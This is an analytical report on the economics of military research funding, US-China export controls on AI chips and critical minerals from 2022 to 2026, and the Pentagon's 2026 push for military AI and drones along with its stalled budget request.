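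Simply comparing government funding with private research across industries would be misleading, because governments choose whom to fund. If they back industries that are already thriving, private research will rise after the grants even if the grants achieve nothing. Useful grants will seem ineffective if they go to struggling industries. To find funding changes unrelated to how well an industry was doing, Moretti and colleagues looked at military budgets, which rise and fall with wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government.

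Their method uses predicted military research as an instrument, a variable that affects government funding but should have no other connection with private research. If a government raises its military research budget by $1 billion after an attack, and aerospace usually receives 40 per cent of such money and textiles 1 per cent, the predicted increase is $400 million for aerospace and $10 million for textiles, regardless of what each industry actually received. The economists then checked whether private research grew more in the industries with larger predicted increases. For the international data, they based the shares on American and French figures instead of each country's own, so that a government's favouritism towards a particular industry would affect the result less.

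The estimated effects are large in industries that depend on military work. In 2002 the American aerospace industry received about $3 billion in military research funding, which by these estimates led its firms to spend $1.9 billion more of their own money, or 64 cents for each public dollar. Across the United States, private research spending was an estimated $85 billion higher than it would have been without military research funding. The estimates also show effects abroad. When the American government funded more chemical research, for example, private research rose in the German chemical industry as well.

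The instrument cannot completely rule out other explanations. An attack that raises military research also raises demand for weapons, so firms may spend more on research because they expect larger sales. The authors tested for this in several ways, such as controlling for future output and non-research military spending, and concluded that it was not a major source of error.

The method also assumes that geopolitics, not the condition of particular industries, drives the total military research budget. Supporters of the domestic-interest explanation would question this. If aerospace firms saw a promising technology and successfully lobbied for a larger national programme, the technology would raise both the total budget and the firms' own research spending. Researchers using the instrument would then wrongly attribute the rise in private research to public money. This risk is greatest in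 a country where a few industries receive most of the budget.

Governments may also react to each other's research. If Germany funds more work in an industry, France may do the same, and the estimate includes the effects of that reaction. Moretti and colleagues think policymakers would want these effects included, since a government can't raise its research budget and expect others to keep theirs unchanged. Part of the measured effect could therefore come from competition between governments.

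Private research spending is also only a rough measure of knowledge, because extra money may mostly raise scientists' pay if scientists are scarce. The authors found productivity gains, but called them "significant but not overwhelming". They estimate that a one-third increase in American military research between 2001 and 2004 added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Their French firm data were too imprecise to confirm an effect on productivity. They did not compare military research with other public research, so they caution that their results do not show that military research is the best way to encourage innovation.

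### Defence and non-defence research compared

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, made that comparison for the United States. They collected every research appropriation by Congress from 1947 to 2019 for the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA and the two main civilian science agencies, including those agencies' predecessors. They read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to learn the reason for each of 257 large changes in funding. They excluded 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as stimulus packages, because a recession or recovery could itself affect productivity.

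Fieldhouse and Mertens followed the economy for fifteen years after each of the remaining changes. Their main outcome was total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Productivity changed little for several years after an increase in non-defence research, then rose gradually. An increase that added 1 per cent to the government's stock of research raised productivity by about 0.2 per cent after fifteen years. Patents, science doctorates and technical publications also increased. They estimate the return on non-defence research at 140 to 210 per cent.

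They found little evidence that defence research produced a lasting gain in productivity within fifteen years. They called their direct estimates of its return inconclusive because the estimates varied so widely, which does not mean the return is zero.

They suggest several reasons for the difference. The government keeps much military research secret, so fewer people can build on it. Increases in defence research funding mostly paid for development and product improvement by businesses, while a larger share of the non-defence money went to basic research, universities and government laboratories. Military research may also take longer to benefit the rest of the economy. Some of the gain from non-defence research was indirect, because state and local governments gradually built more schools, universities and roads afterwards.

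| | Moretti and colleagues | Fieldhouse and Mertens |
|---|---|---|
| Places and years | 26 developed countries, 1987–2009; French firms, 1980–2015 | United States, 1948–2021 |
| Comparison | Industries and firms that received more or less government research money | The whole economy after changes in research appropriations |
| Time allowed | One year for private research to respond | Up to 15 years |
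| Effect of defence research on private research | Increase | Temporary increase, later reversed |
| Effect of defence research on productivity | Small gain | No clear gain |

The two studies largely measure different things, but they mostly agree where they overlap. Both found that private research rises soon after military research funding does. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that the increase later reverses, which Moretti and colleagues could not have seen because they looked only at the following year's spending. The studies disagree somewhat on productivity, but the gain that Moretti and colleagues estimated from the build-up after 2001 is so small that it would be almost impossible to see in figures for the whole American economy.

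Rivalry between states also drove some of the research classed as non-defence. Fieldhouse and Mertens count NASA as a non-defence agency, and most of the extra non-defence money in their study went to it. They name Sputnik as one of the events behind such increases. The better returns to non-defence research therefore come partly from mostly open, civilian work that Congress funded because of the Soviet Union. Kantor and Whalley found only modest local effects from the Moon programme, but their method could not detect benefits that spread across the country.

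The reasons Fieldhouse and Mertens found for defence increases include the missile gap, President Reagan's build-up and the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences. These findings show how often officials appealed to a rival or a threat. They are weaker evidence of the officials' motives, because Fieldhouse and Mertens relied heavily on public documents.

A study of the Second World War suggests that fifteen years may be too short a period. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced the inventions funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran most American wartime research outside the atomic bomb project. They compared places and technologies that received more of this money with others, before and after the war. The better-funded places became centres of patenting in the same technologies, and their lead lasted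 until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the fields the agency had funded.

Some of this local growth may come from inventors moving from one place to another, so it does not measure how much the country gained. The war was also unusual because the government spent heavily on new fields such as radar, often through universities, and afterwards released much of what it had learned. A modern programme that pays a contractor to improve an existing missile and keeps the results secret is less likely to create a new industry.

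### What secrecy and separation cost

Military research is "often classified to maintain military superiority", as Fieldhouse and Mertens put it, and this limits its benefits to everyone else. The size of this effect is hard to measure because outsiders can't see what remains secret. Researchers can again use the Second World War to study it, because the American patent office put secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications during the war and the government lifted nearly all of them when it ended. An order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from describing the invention or seeking a patent abroad.

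In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Gross found that the secrecy these orders imposed reduced and delayed work that built on the hidden inventions and made the inventions harder to sell. Firms that had received orders also shifted their patenting away from the affected technologies until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended. The orders do seem to have kept the inventions out of public view, as the government intended. The exact size of the effects is hard to isolate because officials chose the most militarily useful fields, such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, which would have changed after the war anyway.

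Scientists can also lose access to foreign research even when no government has classified it. After war broke out in 1914, journals stopped crossing between the two sides, and Allied scientists later boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, shows that scientists on each side cited the other side's recent work less, and that the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike.

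The war killed scientists and diverted others to military work, which could have reduced scientific output after 1914 on its own. To isolate the effect of losing contact with foreign research, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. The first group went on to publish fewer papers in top journals, produce less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduce fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had depended on the top 3 per cent. Losing contact with a small number of leading researchers can therefore cause much of the decline, even if most foreign papers still get through.

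Tension between the United States and China has had smaller measured effects so far. *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon, Raviv Murciano-Goroff and Jiusi Xiao, examines scientists' careers and publications. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to take a doctorate in the United States, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Scientists in China cited American work much less, but American scientists did not cite Chinese work less.

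The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 per cent, while average productivity in China did not measurably change. The study links the American decline to growing hostility towards these scientists. A government that restricts contact to protect its lead in research may therefore weaken its own laboratories first. The study cannot separate the effect of security policy from the effects of trade disputes, visa rules and public hostility, which all worsened in the same years.

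## Computer chips and critical minerals, 2022–2026

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China, and China has restricted sales of several minerals to the United States. Both have used export controls, legal limits on selling certain goods or knowledge abroad, and have given military reasons for some of them. Each already had power over a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can deny it to others, so neither had to buy up the world's supply, as General Groves tried to do with uranium.

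### Where the chokepoints are

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them but has no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's chips and about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processors. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. American firms supply much of the other equipment and most of the design software. US rules cover foreign products made with American technology, so the US government claims authority over chips made in Taiwan.

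China's power over minerals comes more from processing them than from its own deposits. Gallium, used in radar and fast electronics, is a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material of aluminium. Germanium, used in infrared lenses and optical fibre, comes mostly from zinc processing and coal ash. A higher price for either metal brings little new supply until refineries install equipment to recover it. The rare earths are 17 metals that occur together and are hard to separate. Some are used to make the strongest permanent magnets, which go into car motors, wind turbines and missiles.

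| Stage | Main supplier | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Primary gallium | China | 99% |
| Refined germanium | China | 60% |
| Rare-earth mining | China | 70% |
| Rare-earth refining | China | Over 90% |

The refining figure, from Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), matters more than the mining figure because a country with its own mine can still depend on China for refining. MP Materials owns the only large American rare-earth mine, at Mountain Pass in California, and until April 2025 it sent most of its output to China for processing.

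### Moves and countermoves

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The department said China used these goods to produce advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had stated a policy of superiority unusually plainly. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

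| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | |
| July 2023 | | Announces licences for gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Tightens the chip limits | Announces licences for graphite |
| December 2024 | Restricts fast memory for AI chips and more equipment | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
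| April 2025 | Announces high tariffs, then restricts Nvidia's H20 chip | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed firms | Adds five rare earths and covers some foreign-made products |
| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiary rule | Suspends the October controls and the 2024 ban |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote use of chips | Extends both suspensions |

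The first chip rule applied only to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips and sold the modified versions, including the H800, to China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and relied mainly on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The main limit was 4,800. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the rule covered it and the H800, which calculates just as fast. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has fast memory that makes it useful for running trained models.

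American policy became less consistent in 2025. The government restricted sales of the H20 to China in April, then agreed in August to license them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast, for a 25 per cent share. These terms suggest that the government did not think each chip added seriously to a military danger. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, did offer a strategic argument for sales, saying that selling China chips short of the best would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

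The timing of China's mineral restrictions is good evidence that it was reacting to American measures. It announced the export licences for graphite three days after the United States tightened its limits in October 2023, and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony one day after the American controls of December 2024. But it announced the export licences for seven rare earths two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and tariffs have no direct connection with weapons. China restricted minerals in response to economic pressure as well as technology controls.

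China's October 2025 controls went furthest because they covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift compares this to longstanding US controls on foreign-made chips. China also said it would generally refuse exports to foreign militaries. Three weeks later, Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in South Korea, and both sides suspended their latest measures for a year.

### The truce and the rule on remote access

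On 9 November 2026, China extended the pause on its October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the two governments formalised a wider extension of their trade truce the same day. On 24 November, China also extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the official terms.

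China still required licences to export the seven rare earths it had restricted in April 2025, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) noted that China also still banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users. China suspended the ban that hurt American industry in general but kept the one aimed at the American military, which suggests that it valued the general ban mainly as something to trade.

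Between the two Chinese extensions, the United States tightened its own controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which the earlier rules largely allowed. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November, sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" compute, or processing power, to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100 chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its 2024 V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which would have a total processing performance of about 32 million.

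Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many sales there to companies with American headquarters. It formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

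The Commerce Department's export control bureau issued the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. A specialist quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never seen that happen before. The Treasury secretary had led the trade talks with China, so officials may have considered the rule's effect on the truce as well as on Chinese computing, but the authorship alone does not show this.

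China renewed the suspension of its export ban on three minerals five days after new chip controls took effect. It had imposed that ban in December 2024, the day after an earlier round of chip controls. Analysts cited by Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) linked the extension to the timing of the trade truce. A simple action-reaction explanation would have predicted retaliation instead. China may still retaliate, and because it suspended the ban for only two months, it can threaten to reinstate it in the next round of talks.

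### The Pentagon buys into mining

In July 2025, three months after China's first rare-earth licences, the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials. The deal gave it a claim to about 15 per cent of the company and made it the largest shareholder (The Deep Dive, 2026). The Pentagon also promised the company a price, which made the deal an even more direct step into business than the Admiralty's purchase of oil shares in 1914.

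The Pentagon guarantees MP Materials $110 per kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals, for ten years. If the market price is $60, roughly what it was at the time of the deal, the government pays the remaining $50 per kilogram, or $50 million per thousand tonnes. Once a new magnet factory is running, the government will also take 30 per cent of any gain above $110. It has also promised that buyers will take all of the factory's output for ten years.

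The guarantee addresses American mines' vulnerability to Chinese producers, who can increase output until prices fall below a new competitor's costs. Molycorp, an earlier owner of Mountain Pass, reopened the mine when prices were high and went bankrupt in 2015 after they collapsed. Private investors had good reason to fear that this would happen again.

In April 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, made a far larger request for 2027. It asked for $48.7 billion for critical minerals, a seventh of a special $350 billion package. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the money as follows:

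| Programme | Request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial Base Analysis and Sustainment | $24.3 billion | Expanding production of rare earths and other minerals |
| National Defense Stockpile | $18.0 billion | Buying materials to hold in reserve |
| Defense Production Act purchases | $6.4 billion | Mining, processing, metal-making and recycling |

A law passed in July 2025 had already given about $2 billion to the stockpile and $5 billion to mineral supply chains, so the new request was about seven times as large. It covered more than fifty materials.

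Congress had not provided the money by late November. The administration had requested it, like most of the Golden Dome money, through a reconciliation bill instead of the regular defence budget. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's comptroller described such requests as one-off increases that would give the department more freedom over when to spend. In July, House Republicans proposed a reconciliation plan with only $60 billion in total for defence. The House adopted it by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on a plan before the November elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*).

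Republicans then lost both chambers, which left them until January to act. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called $350 billion the minimum, but Rainey (2026) reported in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* that some Pentagon officials were working with congressional committees on a smaller budget. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the full bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

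The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the special request into the regular budget, mainly for weapons, according to its summary, *Defense, 2027*. New multiyear munitions contracts took $40.6 billion, the Golden Dome missile shield $9.4 billion and the F-35 fighter $5.7 billion. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else. Even if all of it went to minerals, the Pentagon would get little more than a quarter of what it requested for them. Senators who accepted the military case for more spending still gave munitions priority over mining.

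The committee also doubted that one-off payments would persuade companies to build factories. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that almost a year after Congress passed the July 2025 law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence money.

### How much of this is military?

The armed forces use only a small part of what these industries produce. Military buyers account for perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of chip sales. The Pentagon has often said that each F-35 contains about 920 pounds of rare-earth materials. At 150 aircraft a year, that comes to about 63 tonnes, while the world's mines produced roughly 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2024.

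A small share can still be essential, because a radar that lacks a few grams of gallium does not work. An analysis reported by The Deep Dive found that China's dominance of gallium threatened 11,000 American defence components. But small quantities are also easy to store, as in the uranium case, where 100 tons was enough to run an atomic programme. If the Pentagon's only aim were to keep its weapons factories running, a modest reserve would meet much of its need.

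The best reply is that military orders are too small to keep a mine or refinery open, so a government that wants a secure source in a long war may have to support an industry that sells mostly to civilians. This would justify the Pentagon's price guarantee for MP Materials, which is hard to explain as an ordinary investment because it was nearly twice the market price. But the same reasoning could justify supporting almost any industry that sells to the armed forces. MP Materials also gained a civilian customer within a week of the Pentagon deal, when Apple agreed to buy $500 million of its magnets.

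Officials have openly said they want more than military supply. The Pentagon's budget document ties the money to a "once-in-a-century revival of American industry". The White House's *Rebuilding Our Military* (2026) lists American jobs first among the benefits of the minerals spending, followed by less reliance on foreign production and a secure supply for defence technology. The same budget proposed another $13 billion to help civilian agencies rebuild mineral supply chains, according to DLA Piper's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026), which suggests that military need was not the only reason for the spending.

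Under American law, the stockpile exists only for national defence, not for economic ends. But national defence legally includes "essential civilian needs" in an emergency, so the Pentagon can buy materials for civilian factories. The Pentagon asked for enough money to cover "all critical materials risks", a worst-case standard with no obvious upper limit.

Companies stood to gain from the minerals money and asked for it. The head of the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents weapons makers, welcomed the request and praised its support for domestic minerals, according to Manufacturing Dive. In August 2026 Trump met more than 200 mining executives and other guests and announced federal investments that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) put at over $2 billion. Prestige also played a part. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Administration to Invest $3 Billion in Minerals Projects* (2026)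 reports that Trump told them the United States was reclaiming its place as "the minerals superpower of the world".

Company interests explain the chip controls much less well. Nvidia opposed them, and the restriction on the H20 chip alone led it to write off $4.5 billion. The government imposed the 2022 controls even though they hurt some of America's most valuable firms, which makes the military reason more credible. The 2025 licences fit the commercial explanation better, since Nvidia regained sales and the government took a share. The exemption for American companies in the 2026 rule also favours American cloud firms over foreign ones, although the government may have exempted American firms because they are easier to supervise.

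Bargaining leverage best explains why the United States and China suspended so many controls they had called necessary for security once they had a trade deal to protect. China's rare-earth licences gave it leverage by disrupting car production. In May 2025 Ford stopped making the Explorer in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets. China could put pressure on Washington sooner through car factories than through weapons production, because military suppliers need so little rare-earth material.

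The American push for minerals was still a reaction to China. Officials had known about the dependence since at least 2010, when China restricted rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan, but they had spent comparatively little on reducing it. They committed large sums after China imposed export licences in April 2025. In June 2026 the House also passed a bipartisan bill on working with other countries to secure minerals (Merino, 2026, *House passes bill to ease China's chokehold on critical minerals supply*). But the United States was reacting to a threat to its whole economy, and China had not gained a new weapon.

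### Did denying chips slow China?

DeepSeek has given some of the best evidence that the controls hurt. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. DeepSeek had little to gain by admitting that it was short of chips, although companies that want a rule changed have a reason to exaggerate the harm it does.

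The supply of Chinese chips supports the same conclusion. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending his own policy, but without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories do need more steps to print each advanced chip, which raises costs and causes more defects.

Despite the controls, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by only some months in late 2026, partly because the controls had gaps. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule, and other companies rented chips abroad or bought smuggled ones. DeepSeek also found ways to train a model with less computing power, which the shortage probably encouraged. The small gap between Chinese and American models is therefore weak evidence about what cutting off chips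 completely would have done.

Critics argue that US export controls built up a Chinese rival to the American chip industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Huang wanted permission to sell more, but China's later actions support part of his argument. When the United States was again willing to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip later that year, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. Chinese buyers who could no longer count on American chips had turned to Huawei.

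China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund in 2014 and a second in 2019. A few months before the October 2022 controls, SMIC, its leading chipmaker, was already producing chips with features comparable to those TSMC made in 2018. A third fund, worth about $47 billion, followed in 2024, and Chinese factories bought large amounts of foreign equipment while they still could. The controls probably gave Chinese chip designers more customers and the government more urgency, but they also withheld the machines Chinese factories most needed. They may have both sped up China's effort to replace foreign chips and slowed its progress in making the most advanced ones.

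There is much less evidence about weapons. *Silicon Twist*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. The Chinese military was therefore using chips that the United States later restricted, but in quantities small enough to smuggle in a few suitcases. Most weapons run on older chips that the controls never covered. If the controls have weakened the Chinese military, they have probably done so indirectly, by holding back civilian companies whose AI models it might adopt.

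China's controls have affected at least one American military supplier. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a maker of drone parts had delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for magnets outside China.

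## The Pentagon's AI build-up of 2026

American officials had designed the chip controls to slow China's progress in AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the American armed forces to become "AI-first" to speed up their own use of the technology. In April the Pentagon asked Congress for $102.5 billion for AI and autonomous systems, which can carry out tasks with little or no human control. By late November Congress had approved none of it.

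### The January memorandum

Hegseth gave the order in the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a six-page memorandum dated 9 January. He called the goal "Military AI Dominance" and sought it because he expected AI to change the character of warfare within ten years, a change he described as a race. He believed the United States was already ahead and wanted it to build on its lead.

When officials in earlier arms races cited a rival, they usually gave a number, such as the 21 German ships of 1909 or the hundreds of Soviet missiles forecast for 1960. In his memorandum, Hegseth gave no number, referred to "our adversaries" without naming a country, described no foreign weapon and did not estimate when anyone might catch up. He mentioned "the AI arms race" in passing, as if his readers already accepted that there was one. The memorandum had a classified annex, so he may have had evidence he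 did not publish.

He said that commercial innovation in the American private sector was fuelling the race. He wanted AI suppliers to get their newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. Officials would judge progress by how quickly units received AI and how much they used it. None of these measures depends on what China or Russia has, and much of the memorandum describes a military trying to keep up with its own country's companies.

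Hegseth used the belief in a race to justify taking more risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, a term AI researchers use for making a system pursue the goals people intend. He also set up a board that could waive the department's own rules when they delayed AI, and warned that exercises without meaningful use of AI could lose funding.

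Hegseth chose seven lead projects to show the new pace. Each had a single leader, who had to report progress every month and arrange a first demonstration within six months. Several involved AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Fighting | Elite units and technology firms test ways of fighting with and against AI |
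| Agent Network | Fighting | AI agents help commanders plan campaigns and choose and attack targets |
| Ender's Foundry | Fighting | Better simulations of combat |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterring enemies through changing pressure instead of fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Giving three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models |
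| Enterprise Agents | Administration | AI agents for office work |

### What the Pentagon asked for

In April the Department of War requested $500 million for the seven projects, half of one per cent of the total for AI and autonomy. The large sums were for drones and computers. The projects could also draw on money from the July 2025 budget law and on a reserve that Hegseth had mentioned in the memorandum.

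| Item | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Drones, defences against drones, and their support | $53.6 billion |
| AI computing, mostly government-owned | $46.0 billion |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details secret) | $2.4 billion |
| The seven lead projects | $0.5 billion |

Only part of the drone money was for AI. The Pentagon asked for $4.5 billion, about 8 per cent of the drone total, for the software and controls that let autonomous systems work together. The rest of the request was $16.9 billion to buy unmanned aircraft, vehicles and vessels, $14.4 billion to protect more than 250 sites from drone attack, $13.5 billion for supply, and $4.3 billion for people, training and maintenance.

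The computing request departed from the January memorandum, in which Hegseth had planned to use the "hundreds of billions" that private companies were investing. In April the Pentagon complained that its offices had wasted money by buying AI chips separately. It wanted a shared system with regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, and containers of equipment that troops could take into the field. Contractors would still own and run some of the system.

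Most of the drone money was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that tests drones and the software for controlling them. The group received $225.9 million in 2026, and the request for 2027 was $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. This overstates the growth in drone spending because other parts of the Pentagon were already buying drones. Roll Call's *Spending bill would block DHS from arming long range drones* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to spend $13.4 billion on autonomous and remotely operated systems in 2026. If the two totals cover roughly the same things, the 2027 request was about four times the planned spending for 2026.

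The Pentagon requested the group's budget as research and development money, although the plan included leased storage sites, shipping containers and training. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps plan the size of the forces, said the Pentagon can buy equipment with research money, but usually not in large quantities. A budget total labelled "research" can therefore be a poor measure of how much new knowledge the money will produce.

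### From request to appropriation

The Pentagon can spend the money it requests only after Congress appropriates it by passing a law that provides a sum for a purpose. Congress also passes a yearly defence policy bill, which can authorise programmes but does not fund them. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of that bill would create a new military command for autonomous systems, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The command would give these weapons a permanent advocate in future budget debates, whatever China does.

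The Pentagon put only $1 billion of the drone group's request in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion, and all $46 billion for computing, depended on the same reconciliation bill as most of the money for Golden Dome and critical minerals. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, told reporters that the Pentagon tried to put fast-changing technology in that bill. The United States Studies Centre's *Trump, Congress and the battle for the defence budget* links funding through reconciliation to domestic politics, because it kept presidential priorities such as Golden Dome away from regular oversight.

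Relying on the reconciliation bill was also a gamble, because Congress could pass the regular budget without it. In June, the House Appropriations Committee called splitting munitions money between the two bills "risky and uncoordinated", according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators approve $1T defense bill, adopt ‘War Department’ renaming* (2026). By August, Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) listed the drone group first among those that would lose the most if the reconciliation bill failed.

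The regular bills replaced little of the money. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* lists $1 billion for the group, the amount the Pentagon had put in the regular budget. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed another $3 billion but spread it across the armed services.

| Stage | Money for the drone group |
|---|---|
| Received for 2026 | $225.9 million |
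| Requested for 2027 (April 2026) | $54.6 billion |
| House committee bill (June 2026) | $1 billion |
| Senate committee draft (November 2026) | $3 billion extra, spread across the services |
| Approved by Congress for 2027 (late November 2026) | Nothing yet |

If the Senate's $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the drone group will get about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted for it, which is still nearly eighteen times what it received in 2026. The computing plan probably fared worse. The senators moved money from the special request into the regular budget, but at most about $10 billion of it remained after munitions, Golden Dome, the F-35 and the drone group. Even all of that would cover less than a quarter of the $46 billion sought for AI computing.

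By late November, the reconciliation bill had little chance of passing. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reports that Jodey Arrington, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee, thought the Senate's plan could not pass the House without spending cuts to pay for it. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee for defence spending, said on 21 November that Congress was out of time. Coons expected a final defence budget closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion requested, according to *Coons* (Beinart, 2026). Neither chamber had passed its regular defence bill, according to a news report reproduced on VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons* page. A temporary law was funding the Pentagon until 11 December. Such laws usually hold programmes near the previous year's level, which for the drone group was $225.9 million.

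The Republicans who resisted the request did not dispute the threat from China. Representative Eli Crane told Santaliz that he was willing to fund the Pentagon but objected to adding the cost to the national debt. Senators on the spending committee wanted annual budgets instead of one-off payments. The request's failure is therefore weak evidence that Congress doubted the threat. It shows that talk of a race was not enough to overcome ordinary objections about debt and procedure, even with one party in control of the White House and both chambers.

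Total military spending was still rising quickly. Forecast International calculated that the regular $1.1 trillion budget was $91 billion more than everything Congress had provided for 2026, including that year's share of the July 2025 law. Senators put most of the money they salvaged from the special request into missiles, because the war with Iran had used up American stocks. Their draft gave these immediate shortages priority over a possible future race in AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* had predicted that failure of the bill would force hard choices between advanced weapons and cheap drones.

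### China, Ukraine or suppliers?

China is the most likely rival behind the request, though Hegseth did not name it. The drone group took over Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for use in the Pacific. The Biden administration had announced Replicator in 2023 to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Senate Appropriations Committee also listed China first among adversaries, ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea, in its explanation of the 2027 bill.

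The war in Ukraine had more influence on the choice of weapons. The Pentagon cited "lessons learned from recent conflicts" to justify its drone request, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes Ukraine as the clearest case of a smaller war serving as a laboratory for military AI. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry Nvidia computing modules that help them recognise targets near the end of their flight. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Neither side has used fully autonomous swarms, but the war has cut the time needed to develop new systems from years to months.

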